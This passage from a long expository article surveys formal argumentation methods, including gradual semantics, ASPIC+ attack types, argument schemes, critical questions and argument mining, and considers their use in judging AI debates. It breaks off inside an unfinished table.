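If an argument has a base strength of 0.5, one attacker at 0.8 and one supporter at 0.6, then g = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the final strength is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4.

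Nico Potyka's quadratic energy model adds strengths instead of multiplying. The energy E is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. With h = E² / (1 + E²), the final strength is

- σ(x) = τ(x) · (1 − h) if E is negative or zero
- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · h if E is positive

For the same argument, E = −0.2, h is about 0.04, and the final strength is 0.48. Squaring makes small imbalances matter very little. The two formulas can differ a lot, as these cases with a base strength of 0.5 show:

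| Attackers | Supporters | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The second row comes from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), which describes such disagreements as a problem even for simple graphs.

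### Graphs with cycles

If a graph has no cycles, a program can compute all these strengths in one pass, starting from the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. If the graph has cycles, the program starts from the base strengths and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) reports that the weighted h-categoriser always converges to a unique result.

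DF-QuAD's designers meant it only for graphs without cycles, according to *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022). *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) gives a graph of two arguments on which neither DF-QuAD nor quadratic energy settles on final strengths. Each argument attacks itself and supports the other, and their base strengths are 0.9 and 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.90 to 0.18, then 0.96, then 0.06, and keeps swinging.

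To address this, Potyka moves each strength only a small part of the way towards the value given by the formula, then recalculates. As the steps shrink towards zero, this becomes the differential equation dσ/dt = (the formula's value) − σ. Both rules then settle when applied to the two-argument graph. In 2018 Potyka had neither a proof that quadratic energy always settles in this version nor an example where it doesn't.

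Another solution is to divide the combined attacks and supports by a constant, which guarantees convergence if the constant is large enough. But this also makes it harder for evidence to change a strength. In one of Potyka's examples, ten attackers at 0.9 reduce a base strength of 0.9 to 0.01 under quadratic energy. Dividing the combined attacks and supports by 5 reduces it only to 0.21, and 5 is still too small to guarantee convergence when an argument has ten attackers. Debate trees avoid this trade-off because they have no cycles.

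### From a number to a winner

None of these formulas comes with a threshold for winning. Han and colleagues count a claim as true if its strength is at least 0.5. With that threshold, the h-categoriser happens to agree with the grounded rule about the bridge, since r has a strength of exactly 0.50 without e and 0.46 with it. They no longer agree if someone raises a third objection and the supporters answer it. That objection still has a strength of 0.5 after the reply, so r falls to 0.40. With ten answered objections, r falls to 0.17. An opponent could therefore win by raising many objections, even if the supporters answer all of them.

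Comparing two rival answers avoids the need for a threshold. Potyka adapts an example from the DF-QuAD article in which a council must choose between building a cycle path and repairing existing roads. Both options start at 0.5. The path is supported by cyclists' complaints about dangerous roads (0.7) and by the benefit to the council's green image, which has a base strength of 0.5 and three attackers. Pothole accidents (0.9) support repairs, and traffic disruption (0.2) counts against them. Quadratic energy gives the path 0.72 and repairs 0.66, while DF-QuAD gives 0.86 and 0.85. Reducing the strength of the cyclists' complaints from 0.70 to 0.65 reverses the DF-QuAD ranking, and few judges could defend a difference that small.

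A judge can also work backwards from final strengths to the base strengths that would produce them, as *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* describes. Under the weighted h-categoriser, an argument's base strength equals its final strength multiplied by one plus the sum of its attackers' final strengths. If a judge gives r a final strength of 0.9 and leaves its attackers a and b at 0.50 and 0.67, r would need a base strength of 1.95, which is above the maximum of 1. The judge must then revise one of these strengths or use a different formula. Someone who wants a particular answer could also use this method to find base strengths that produce it.

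### Principles for comparing the formulas

Theorists compare gradual rules by listing properties that a reasonable rule should have. Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim proposed a long list, and Pietro Baroni, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni grouped many such properties under two principles, balance and monotonicity. Balance links any change from an argument's base strength to a difference between its attackers and its supporters. Under monotonicity, stronger attackers or weaker supporters must not make an argument stronger. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both satisfy these principles, but that only quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity, under which stronger attackers or weaker supporters must make the argument weaker.

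The table compares the two rules with Amgoud and Ben-Naim's Euler-based semantics, which uses the same energy as Potyka's model but a different influence function. The table covers arguments whose base strength is strictly between 0 and 1.

| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more attacker with positive strength always lowers an argument's strength | No | Yes | Yes |
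| Attacks and supports have mirror-image effects (duality) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enough evidence can move any strength close to 0 or 1 (open-mindedness) | Yes | Yes | No |
| An equally strong attacker and supporter cancel out (Franklin) | No | Yes | Yes |

DF-QuAD breaks the first principle because one attacker of strength 1 reduces the attackers' product to zero, so further attackers have no effect. If a supporter also has strength 1, both products are zero and the argument keeps its base strength, however many arguments are on each side. Neither problem arises if every base strength is below 1, so a judge who uses DF-QuAD should avoid assigning 1 to anything disputable. Euler-based semantics fails open-mindedness because it can't reduce a strength below the square of the base strength. An argument that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.81 no matter how many attackers it has.

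Published comparisons disagree about whether DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity and open-mindedness. Alfano and colleagues list it as failing both. The disagreement over monotonicity is probably about definitions, since Mossakowski and Neuhaus note that Amgoud and Ben-Naim's version requires every extra attacker or supporter to make a difference. Potyka seems to be right that DF-QuAD satisfies open-mindedness, because a single attacker of strength 1, with no supporters, reduces any argument's strength to 0.

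The Franklin principle takes its name from Benjamin Franklin's way of crossing out pros and cons of equal weight. Alfano and colleagues object that it doesn't account for the size of the imbalance relative to the total on both sides. Under quadratic energy, for example, an argument with a base strength of 1 falls to 0.2 whether it has two attackers of strength 1 or 102 such attackers and 100 equally strong supporters. They propose rules that do account for this, so a nearly even dispute leaves the argument close to its base strength.

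Neither view is right for every case. If the arguments were independent witnesses of equal reliability, the result under Bayes' rule would depend only on the difference between the two sides, as it does with quadratic energy. If they were posts on a website where people repeat each other, a lead of two among 202 arguments would mean very little. Mossakowski and Neuhaus treat the Franklin principle as optional and doubt that everyone will agree on one rule.

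They also point out that on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a rejected argument does no harm to the claim it was meant to support. On a scale from −1 to 1, an argument that readers had firmly rejected could count against that claim. Whether it should is an open question. A bad reason for closing the bridge doesn't make closing it a worse idea, but it may make people trust the speaker less.

### Weights on attacks

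Attacks can also have weights, so that an objection's relevance is scored separately from its truth. Suppose the opponents again say that the mayor owns a bicycle shop. The claim may be true and have a strength of 1, but its attack on the proposal might have a weight of only 0.05. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes a version of the h-categoriser that multiplies each attacker's strength by such a weight. DF-QuAD can do the same, and the objection about the mayor's shop would then lower r by at most 5%. The judge still has to decide how relevant each objection is, but a debater no longer needs to use a turn to point out that an objection has little relevance.

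Another method keeps Dung's yes-or-no verdicts but lets the judge ignore some attacks, up to a total weight called the inconsistency budget. Suppose e's attack on d has a weight of 1 and every other attack in the bridge graph has a weight of 5. With a budget of 1, the judge may ignore e's attack, and the grounded extension becomes {c, d, e, r}. The budget allows this set to be inconsistent, since it contains both d and its attacker e. Stefano Bistarelli and Francesco Santini survey weighted frameworks, including ways of relaxing attacks, in the Journal of Applied Logics' special issue.

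The smallest budget that lets r stand measures how much a judge has to overlook to accept it. If r is a proposal facing fifty trivial, unanswered objections, each with a weight of 1, it needs a budget of 50, so trivial objections add up but no single one rules the proposal out.

The number of possible sets of attacks to ignore doubles with each added attack, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical. On a tree, however, a program can find the set with the lowest total weight that makes an argument acceptable in one pass from the leaves. For each attack on an argument, it compares the weight of that attack with the lowest total weight it would have to ignore to defeat the attacker. It then adds up the smaller value from each comparison.

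### Two kinds of uncertainty

Probabilities can enter an argument graph in two ways. The constellations approach treats it as uncertain which arguments and attacks belong in the graph. It applies one of Dung's rules to every possible graph, then adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which an argument is accepted. If there is a 30% chance that the objection about the barrier is sound enough to include, and everything else in the bridge graph is certain, r has a 70% chance of being accepted.

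The calculation is hard because there can be so many graphs. Six uncertain arguments give 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs, and sixty give more than a billion billion. Alfano and colleagues put the difficulty as high as FP^#P-complete. Problems at that level include counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which is believed to be much harder than finding one.

The epistemic approach takes the graph as given and assigns each argument a degree of belief. The attacks limit which combinations are reasonable. One common requirement is that nobody should believe both an argument and its attacker to a degree above 0.5. A reader can still doubt an argument that nobody has attacked, as in Müller's semantics. But the graph doesn't determine the beliefs, so someone has to ask people for them. Describing every combination of belief in six arguments can take 63 numbers. Many sets of beliefs may also satisfy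 the same requirements while favouring different winners.

### Are strengths probabilities?

The main objection to gradual semantics is that a strength of 0.64 looks like a probability but usually isn't one. If a forecaster assigns a probability of 64% to many claims, about 64% of them should turn out to be true. There is no similar test for a strength that comes partly from votes or from an arbitrary curve. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) say the strengths in their debate system can be interpreted as Bayesian credences, yet they allow a claim to be as strong as its weakest premise. If a claim needs two independent premises that each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true is only 0.25.

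In one important case, DF-QuAD does compute a probability. Take a tree that contains only attacks, and suppose each argument belongs in the graph with a probability equal to its base strength, independently of the others. An argument is accepted if it belongs in the graph and none of its attackers is accepted. The branches below different attackers share no arguments, so their probabilities multiply:

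P(x) = τ(x) · ∏(1 − P(y)) over the attackers

DF-QuAD reduces to the same formula when there are no supporters. Its result is then the exact answer under the constellations approach, and a program can compute it in linear time. If every base strength is 1, the final strengths are all 0 or 1 and match the grounded labels.

This no longer works when the same evidence matters in two places. Suppose c and d, the replies to the two objections, both rely on one consultant's report, and there is a 20% chance that the report is unreliable. We can represent that possibility as an argument with a base strength of 0.2 that attacks both replies, leave out e, and give everything else a base strength of 1. DF-QuAD gives each reply 0.8 and each objection 0.2, so r gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the replies either both hold or both fail, so the true probability of r is 0.8.

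The error can also make a claim look too strong. Under DF-QuAD, two supporters at 0.8 count as much as one supporter at 0.96, even if both repeat the same witness's testimony. Splitting one reason into two can inflate the claim's strength in a similar way.

The graph in this example includes the dependence, but DF-QuAD can't take it into account. Each step of the calculation uses only the strengths of an argument's direct attackers and supporters, not where those strengths came from. Mossakowski and Neuhaus defend this restriction because it lets a person explain any argument's strength using only the arguments immediately around it.

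A Bayesian network handles dependence properly. It is a graph of uncertain statements, with a probability for each statement under every combination of its parents' truth values. The bridge example, with its six statements and five arrows, needs twelve probabilities as a Bayesian network but six base strengths as a quantitative bipolar framework. The gap grows quickly as statements gain parents, since a statement with ten parents needs 1,024 probabilities. Computing exact answers from a large network is also hard in general, although networks with few interconnections are manageable.

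Another difference, Potyka points out, is that arguments affect each other only in the direction of the arrows, while in probabilistic methods influence usually runs both ways. Suppose hospital records show that ambulances were late during a trial closure. In a Bayesian network, this would raise the probability of the ambulance objection (b) and lower the probability that emergency vehicles had access (d). In an argument graph, the records would support b but leave d unchanged unless someone also drew an attack on d.

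Some gradual rules are closer to Bayesian reasoning than others. One that Potyka published in 2021 converts the base strength to log-odds, adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. Bayes' rule works the same way for independent pieces of evidence, provided each number is the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone still has to supply numbers with that meaning, and the rule counts evidence twice when two arguments draw on the same source.

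The strongest reason for a debate judge to use gradual rules is that they take little computation and are easy to trace. A judge can reasonably use them to find the arguments that affect the result most, or to test whether small changes in the base strengths change the verdict. Treating the root's final strength as the probability that an answer is true requires much more justification, including evidence that the arguments are independent.

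### Tests against human judgment

Rahwan and colleagues designed their experiment to test Dung's rules, but it also provides a rough check on the formulas. An objection B lowered confidence in an argument A, and a reply C to B restored about three-fifths of the loss. The h-categoriser also predicts a partial recovery, but of only a third of the loss. A's strength falls from 1 to 0.5 when B appears and rises to 0.67 when C appears.

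Under DF-QuAD, the share restored equals C's strength, so three-fifths would fit a strength of about 0.6. C should then also remove three-fifths of B's strength, but it lowered people's confidence in B by only about a quarter, with ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale. DF-QuAD therefore doesn't fit both results well, though different people supplied the two sets of ratings.

*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), by Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter, tested these ideas more directly. Participants judged dialogues revealed in five stages. The results supported the epistemic approach to probability. They also favoured including explicit support links, because Dung's notion of defence could not explain some of the positive relations participants saw between statements. Participants also saw attacks that the researchers had not intended, and indirect conflicts in bipolar frameworks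 could explain many of these.

Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srdjan Vesic and others as evidence that the principles behind gradual semantics closely match human judgments of argument strength. Vesic co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. Human agreement with the general principles also gives little help in choosing a formula. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy share most of the principles, but on Alfano and colleagues' example with three arguments bearing on one claim, quadratic energy gives the claim almost twice the strength that DF-QuAD does.

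## Kinds of attack, argument schemes and critical questions

In the bridge graph, the arrow from the slow barrier (e) to emergency access (d) doesn't show which part of d is wrong. An ambulance crew might deny that the barrier opens for them, or agree that it opens but deny that this is enough. Structured argumentation shows the difference by writing out the premises, inference steps and conclusion inside each node. ASPIC+, one such framework, grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. It builds arguments from rules and turns them into an ordinary Dung graph, from which a program can compute extensions.

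### Three places to attack

ASPIC+ arguments use strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which only create a presumption in favour of theirs. Their premises are either axioms, which nobody may dispute, or ordinary premises, which anyone may. Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* explains the three kinds of attack with an example in which a speaker believes that a man named John was in Holland Park one morning and concludes that he was in London.

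- **Undermining** attacks an ordinary premise. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which counts against the premise that John was in Holland Park.
- **Rebutting** attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step. Suppose the speaker adds a reason for the premise, which is that she saw John while jogging. "John was in Holland Park" is now a conclusion drawn from her eyesight, and Jan's testimony rebuts it.
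- **Undercutting** attacks the step itself. Jan is John's friend, and John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning. This doesn't show that John was not in Amsterdam, but it removes the reason for believing Jan.

The philosopher John Pollock introduced undercutters. In his best-known example, an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red. If someone points out that a red light is shining on the object, its appearance no longer supports that conclusion, though the light gives no reason to think that the object is another colour.

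Frameworks that don't represent the internal structure of arguments can achieve something similar by letting an argument attack an arrow between two others. A survey in the Journal of Applied Logics special issue gives a trial as an example. The defence says that the accused did not intend to kill, and the prosecution replies that he threw a sharp knife at the victim. The defence then says that he habitually threw the knife at his wife's foot when drunk. This last point attacks the link between the throw and the intention, not the claim that he threw the knife.

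An objector cannot attack a strict step or its conclusion. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction has to accept the conclusion, so the objector must find fault with something earlier in the argument. This is why Bob, in the prime-counting debate, has to name the half he disputes instead of just denying the total.

Showing the structure inside each node also helps with irrelevant attacks. In Dung's framework, "the mayor owns a bicycle shop" could defeat the proposal to close the bridge just because somebody drew an arrow from one to the other. In ASPIC+, an attacker's conclusion must deny a premise, a conclusion or the use of a defeasible rule in the target, and a claim about the mayor's shop does none of these. The opponents would have to add "so nobody should trust the mayor's recommendation", which undercuts the proposal only if its supporters relied on that recommendation.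 They could still invent a rule that a mayor who owns a bicycle shop makes every closure a bad idea. ASPIC+ doesn't check whether a rule is sensible, but the judge can see the rule and reject it.

Some theorists prefer to have only one kind of attack, so they treat every exception as the denial of a hidden premise, such as "the speaker's eyesight was working normally". This makes the graph simpler, but Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, describes a difficulty with writing rules of thumb as premises in classical logic. Classical logic turns any statement of the form "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". "If someone is a man, he usually has no beard" would then give "if someone has a beard, he is usually not a man". Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have beards and none of 1,000 women do. The first statement is true, because 90% of the men have no beard, but the second is false,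 because everyone with a beard is a man.

Reversed rules also create unwanted arguments. Suppose an observer reports that Tweety is a penguin. In a classical system, one can argue that Tweety is a normal bird with respect to flying, that penguins are not, and therefore that the observer was mistaken. Designers can block this argument by ranking the assumptions, but critics call that ad hoc. With defeasible rules, the argument against the observer never arises.

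### When an attack succeeds

An attack in ASPIC+ is only a conflict between two arguments. Dung's rules apply to defeats, which are the attacks that succeed. An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds unless the part under attack is strictly stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength, and the only way to answer it is to attack it.

Two defeasible arguments with opposite conclusions rebut each other, so the arrow runs both ways until a preference removes one direction. This matters for a debate tree, in which every reply is supposed to defeat its target without being attacked back. If b is "the bridge is on the hospital route, so its closure will delay ambulances" and d is "emergency vehicles keep access, so its closure will not delay ambulances", the two rebut each other, and the one-way arrow from d to b reflects a judgment that d is stronger. Argument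 e, about the slow barrier, undercuts d's step from access to punctuality, so the arrow from e to d needs no such judgment. Cramer and Guillaume's participants, who saw most of the supposedly one-way attacks as mutual, may have been noticing rebuttals with no stated preference.

ASPIC+ leaves the choice of preferences to the user. Modgil and Prakken describe two ways to derive them from a ranking of the rules and premises. Last-link ordering compares only the final defeasible rules of two arguments, while weakest-link ordering takes account of every uncertain element in them. They illustrate the difference with two disputes of the same form:

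| | Longer argument | Shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| Library | He snores, so he is misbehaving, so the library may deny him access | He is a professor, so the library may not deny him access |
| Whisky | She was born in Scotland, so she is Scottish, so she likes whisky | She loves fitness, so she does not like whisky |

In both cases, the longer argument's last rule ranks above the shorter argument's rule, but its first rule and premise rank below their counterparts. The longer argument therefore wins under last-link ordering and loses under weakest-link ordering. Last-link ordering seems right for the library example, because the real conflict is between two rules about access. In the whisky example, doubt about whether she is Scottish should carry over to what she drinks, so weakest-link ordering seems right. A debate about closing a bridge mixes predictions about ambulances with rules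 about what a council ought to do, so neither ordering suits the whole debate.

Debaters can also argue about the preferences themselves. In one of Prakken's examples, two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report a cabinet minister's illness. One cites a principle of privacy, and the other a principle that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first then argues that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that privacy has priority in such cases. A judge can assess this argument more easily than the relative weight of two principles.

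### Keeping the accepted claims consistent

Someone who accepts a set of arguments also accepts whatever follows from them, and early systems did not always respect this. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, show the problem with four rules about another John:

- He wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so presumably he is married.
- He often stays out late with his friends, so presumably he is a bachelor.
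- If he is married, he has a wife (strict).
- If he is a bachelor, he does not have a wife (strict).

In the original ASPIC system, the arguments "John has a wife" and "John does not have a wife" attack each other, but nothing attacks "John is married" or "John is a bachelor". The grounded extension therefore contains the last two arguments, so John is both married and a bachelor, while whether he has a wife remains undecided. Applying the strict rules to these two conclusions immediately produces a contradiction.

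Caminada and Amgoud propose three requirements:

- **Direct consistency:** no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- **Closure:** anything that follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules is also accepted.
- **Indirect consistency:** the accepted conclusions lead to no contradiction even after someone applies all the strict rules to them.

The married bachelor example satisfies direct consistency but violates closure and indirect consistency. Any system that satisfies direct consistency and closure also satisfies indirect consistency.

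Part of their solution is to add the transposed form of each strict rule. "If he is married, he has a wife" also gives "if he does not have a wife, he is not married". The evidence that John is a bachelor now leads to an argument that he is not married, and the evidence that he is married leads to an argument that he is not a bachelor. The grounded rule then accepts neither that he is married nor that he is a bachelor.

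This is not enough for the preferred rule, because the original system still lets "he is a bachelor" attack the strict conclusion "he is not a bachelor", so the set containing both "married" and "bachelor" can defend itself. Caminada and Amgoud's other change allows rebuttals only against the conclusions of defeasible rules, which is why ASPIC+ has that restriction.

Adding all of classical logic as strict rules would cause a different problem, because a contradiction would then imply every statement. If one witness said that a light was red and another said that it was not, an opponent could combine their statements into an argument against an unrelated claim about ambulances. Transposition adds far fewer rules and avoids this problem.

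Contradictions can also involve more than two claims. Suppose supporters of the closure say that the whole scheme will cost at most £1 million, the barrier £600,000 and staffing £500,000. No two of these claims conflict, so a graph that records only conflicts between pairs would accept all three. If the arithmetic is entered as a strict rule with its transpositions, any two claims yield an argument against the third. If all three are equally strong, the grounded rule leaves them undecided, and each preferred extension contains two of them.

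Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, prove that ASPIC+ meets such requirements under certain assumptions, mainly that the axioms are consistent, the strict rules include their transpositions or an equivalent, and the preferences are reasonable in a technical sense. Someone must also have entered the relevant strict rules. Nobody lists them in a free-text debate, so the judge has to notice that the budget doesn't add up.

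### What support means

Attacks are a small part of ordinary argument. Müller cites an analysis of six collections of debates in which 62% of the relations between claims were inferences, 23% were rephrasings and 15% were conflicts. In ASPIC+, many of the inferences belong inside arguments, as steps from premises to conclusions. Theorists who don't represent the internal structure of arguments use support arrows instead, and they have given these arrows several meanings. The table shows three possible meanings of an arrow from x to y.

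| Kind of support | What it requires | What follows from a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Anyone who accepts x must accept y | Rejecting y means rejecting x |
| Necessary | Anyone who accepts y must accept x | Rejecting x means rejecting y |
| Evidential | A chain of support must connect y to accepted evidence | If every chain breaks, y no longer counts |

"Every ambulance will arrive within eight minutes" gives deductive support to "every ambulance will arrive within ten". If the second claim is false because one journey takes eleven minutes, the first is false too. "The council has money for a barrier" gives necessary support to "the barrier will open in May". If the first claim is false, so is the second, but the council could have the money and still not open the barrier in May. A judge who sees an arrow labelled only "support" therefore can't tell whether refuting one claim also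 refutes the other.

In *Argument Acceptance and Commitment in Formal Argumentation*, Dauphin (2020) translates networks with deductive and necessary support into graphs that contain only attacks. A debate could therefore include these kinds of support and still use Dung's rules to decide the verdict.

Support also has little purpose if readers must accept every unattacked claim. In Müller's example, a certified meteorologist named Alexa forecasts rain. If nobody has denied that she made the forecast, a recording of it changes nothing in the graph. The recording matters only if a reader may doubt the claim without attacking it, as Müller allows.

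### When weak attacks add up

ASPIC+ compares arguments one at a time. Suppose a camera shows that the barrier opened promptly, and ten witnesses say that it did not. If each witness is slightly less reliable than the camera, all ten rebuttals fail, even though ten independent witnesses should together outweigh the camera. Irving and colleagues saw the same difficulty in letting one refuted point decide a debate about accumulated evidence.

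Theorists distinguish two ways attacks can combine. In a joint attack, several claims form an objection only when taken together, such as "the barrier takes two minutes to open" and "ambulances have one minute to spare". In accrual, each claim is already an objection on its own, and the objections are weighed together. A debater can handle both by presenting the claims as premises of a single argument, but for accrual somebody still has to judge how strong the combination is. Adding up the separate strengths can give the wrong answer. For example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but rain on a hot day may make a run more pleasant.

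Giovannelli and Kent's debate system uses a fixed formula that rewards making more claims. The strength of an agent's thesis is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by a factor that defaults to n/(n + 1). A single claim at 0.9 gives the thesis a strength of 0.45, while four claims at 0.7 give it 0.56. As with DF-QuAD, a debater could gain by splitting one reason into several.

### Argument schemes

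ASPIC+ specifies where an attack can land but not which attacks are worth trying. Argument schemes help with this. A scheme is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, and its critical questions point to the ways in which arguments of that pattern tend to fail. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno collected dozens of schemes in their 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes*. Argument from expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

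- E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- So A is presumably true.

Modgil and Prakken treat a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. When an argument relies on the word of an expert E, the question "is E biased?" points to the argument that E is biased, which undercuts the step from E's assertion to its truth. The question has no conclusion, so it can't attack anything by itself.

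Prakken applies this to the story about Holland Park. A witness, Bob, testifies that he remembers seeing John in the park. Inferring from this testimony that John was there takes three schemes, for position to know, memory and perception. Bob has since seen a newspaper picture of John in a report about the robbery, which may have distorted his memory and so undercuts the memory step. Jan's friendship with John undercuts the use of Jan's testimony. If both undercutters succeed, neither testimony shows where John was. Without them, the testimonies rebut each other and the judge must compare their strengths.

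### Who has to answer a question

A debater can ask a critical question in a few words, but answering it may take a long investigation. If every question required an answer, a debater could win by asking all six about every expert. Walton and his co-authors therefore distinguish questions that the arguer must answer as soon as they are asked from questions that the objector must back with an argument.

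The Carneades model, which Thomas Gordon, Prakken and Walton published in 2007, builds this distinction into the graph. It has three kinds of premises:

- The person making the argument must establish an ordinary premise.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the person making the argument must establish it.
- An exception blocks the argument only if the objector establishes it.

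The table lists the six questions for argument from expert opinion and the kind of attack each suggests. The last column follows a version of the scheme that Gordon and Walton used.

| Critical question | Kind of attack | Treatment in Carneades |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | Undermining | Assumption |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Undermining | Ordinary premise |
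| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | Undermining | Ordinary premise |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Undercutting | Exception |
| Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say? | Rebutting | Exception |
| Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Undercutting | Assumption |

The kind of attack doesn't determine who has the burden of proof. The questions about trustworthiness and backup evidence both concern the step from assertion to truth, but an objector must show that the expert is untrustworthy, while the person citing the expert must produce the evidence if asked. This seems reasonable, because someone who relies on an expert's report can usually find out what it was based on. The question about expertise is harder to classify. If the person cited is not an expert at all, a premise is false, but if they are a mediocre expert, the argument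 is only weakened.

Carneades also gives each statement a proof standard. A low standard requires only one defensible argument for the statement, while a higher one requires the best argument for it to outweigh the arguments against it. Because a statement either meets its standard or does not, a judge who cannot decide whether an expert is biased treats that exception as unproven and continues. Assigning the burden of proof separately for each question is more precise than giving one debater every undecided case.

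### A template for debate

Schemes could limit what AI debaters may say on each turn. A debater would name a scheme and fill in its premises. The opponent would choose one critical question and offer evidence if that question requires it. The first debater's reply would have to address that question and nothing else.

Suppose the supporters of the bridge closure name argument from expert opinion as their scheme. They say that Dr Lind, a traffic engineer, is an expert on ambulance access and has concluded that the closure will not delay ambulances. The opponents choose the field question and point out that her published work is about private cars. The supporters reply that she led the county's review of ambulance response times. They can't use this turn to mention quieter streets.

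The opponents accept the reply and turn to her trustworthiness. Since untrustworthiness is an exception, they have to support it, and they say that the barrier's manufacturer paid for her study. The supporters answer that the ambulance service took all the measurements and that the manufacturer had no access to them. The judge has to decide whether independent measurements adequately answer the worry about funding, which takes no knowledge of traffic engineering. Every statement has a definite place in the graph. The field objection undermines a premise, the funding objection undercuts the main step, and the last reply undercuts the step from funding to bias.

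Giovannelli and Kent's system draws on the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+ and gives every definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim its own identifier, so that a challenger can specify the target. The effects they report concern the adjudicator's values and the mix of agents, so they don't show whether specifying the target improves a debate.

### Whether people and models can use schemes

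A judge who sees the label "argument from expert opinion" must be able to tell whether it fits. The evidence from annotators is fairly encouraging. When Jacky Visser and colleagues labelled the schemes in transcripts of televised debates from the 2016 US presidential campaign, annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 with each of two catalogues of schemes. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and researchers usually call 0.7 substantial. However, these annotators had training and detailed guidelines, and others had already marked the premises and conclusions, so the result doesn't include disagreement about where an argument begins and ends.

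*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) used the same debates to test whether language models can produce critical questions. It compared questions built from Walton's templates with questions that models wrote, and found that many of the models' questions were not critical. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) followed with a dataset of about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and tested 11 language models without giving them examples.

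The 12th Workshop on Argument Mining ran a competition in 2025 in which each system wrote three critical questions about a passage from a debate. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and otherwise invalid. A system's score was the proportion of its questions that were useful, and the best score was about two-thirds. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the winning system, in which one small open-source model, the Questioner, wrote many candidate questions and another, the Judge, selected the most relevant.

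A debater needs only one good question per turn, so these results are better for debate than they may look. If each question has an independent two-thirds chance of being useful, the chance that at least one of three is useful is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. Choosing a useful question then matters more than the average quality. But the labels measure whether a question could expose a weakness, not whether the argument had one. A competition on debate passages also doesn't test whether a question helps a judge reach the right verdict. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

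### Objections to schemes

The catalogued schemes overlap, and a debater could exploit this. Dr Lind's testimony fits argument from expert opinion, but it also fits the scheme for people in a position to know. That scheme has only three critical questions, about whether the source is in a position to know, made the assertion and is honest. By choosing it, the supporters would avoid the questions about other experts and about evidence. One remedy is to let the opponent use a question from any scheme that fits the argument. The judge would then sometimes have to rule on whether a scheme fits, as well as on the dispute about the bridge.

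Nobody has shown that the list of questions for any scheme is complete, either. For example, the opponents might have a recording of the barrier jamming in frost. This would be strong evidence against Dr Lind's conclusion, but the consistency question covers only other experts. The three kinds of attack in ASPIC+ are a useful fallback. An objection to a written-out argument has to target a premise, a defeasible step or the conclusion of such a step, so a template could offer these as open choices alongside the critical questions. They would cover every part of the argument as written, but not any assumptions the debater left out.

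Schemes may also encourage formulaic objections. A model that has learned the six questions may ask about bias whenever the other side cites an expert, filling the transcript with routine exchanges. Treating untrustworthiness as an exception discourages this, because an opponent gains nothing by alleging bias without evidence. This works less well for assumptions, which an opponent can question without evidence. A debate could limit how many assumptions each side may question, but an opponent might then reach the limit before questioning the false one.

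Schemes help least with obfuscated arguments. Every step of such an argument can follow a recognised scheme and have a plausible answer to each critical question, so the questions don't help the opponent find the false step.

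## Turning prose into a graph

Every rule and formula described so far needs a finished graph, so if a debate is in free text, somebody has to draw the graph before a program can compute a verdict. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, describes the usual steps. The analyst marks the stretches of text that play a part in the argument, decides which are connected, and labels each connection, for example as support or attack. Computational linguists call the automated version argument mining.

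### Four decisions

Suppose a resident sends the council this invented letter:

> The council should close the bridge to cars. The centre would be quieter, and a similar closure in Weston did not reduce trade at the shops there. But Weston has free parking next to its shops. The closure would also push traffic onto Mill Lane, which is too narrow for it and runs past a school.

The table describes two graphs of the letter. Both have the proposal to close the bridge, r, at the root, and both are defensible.

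| Decision | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
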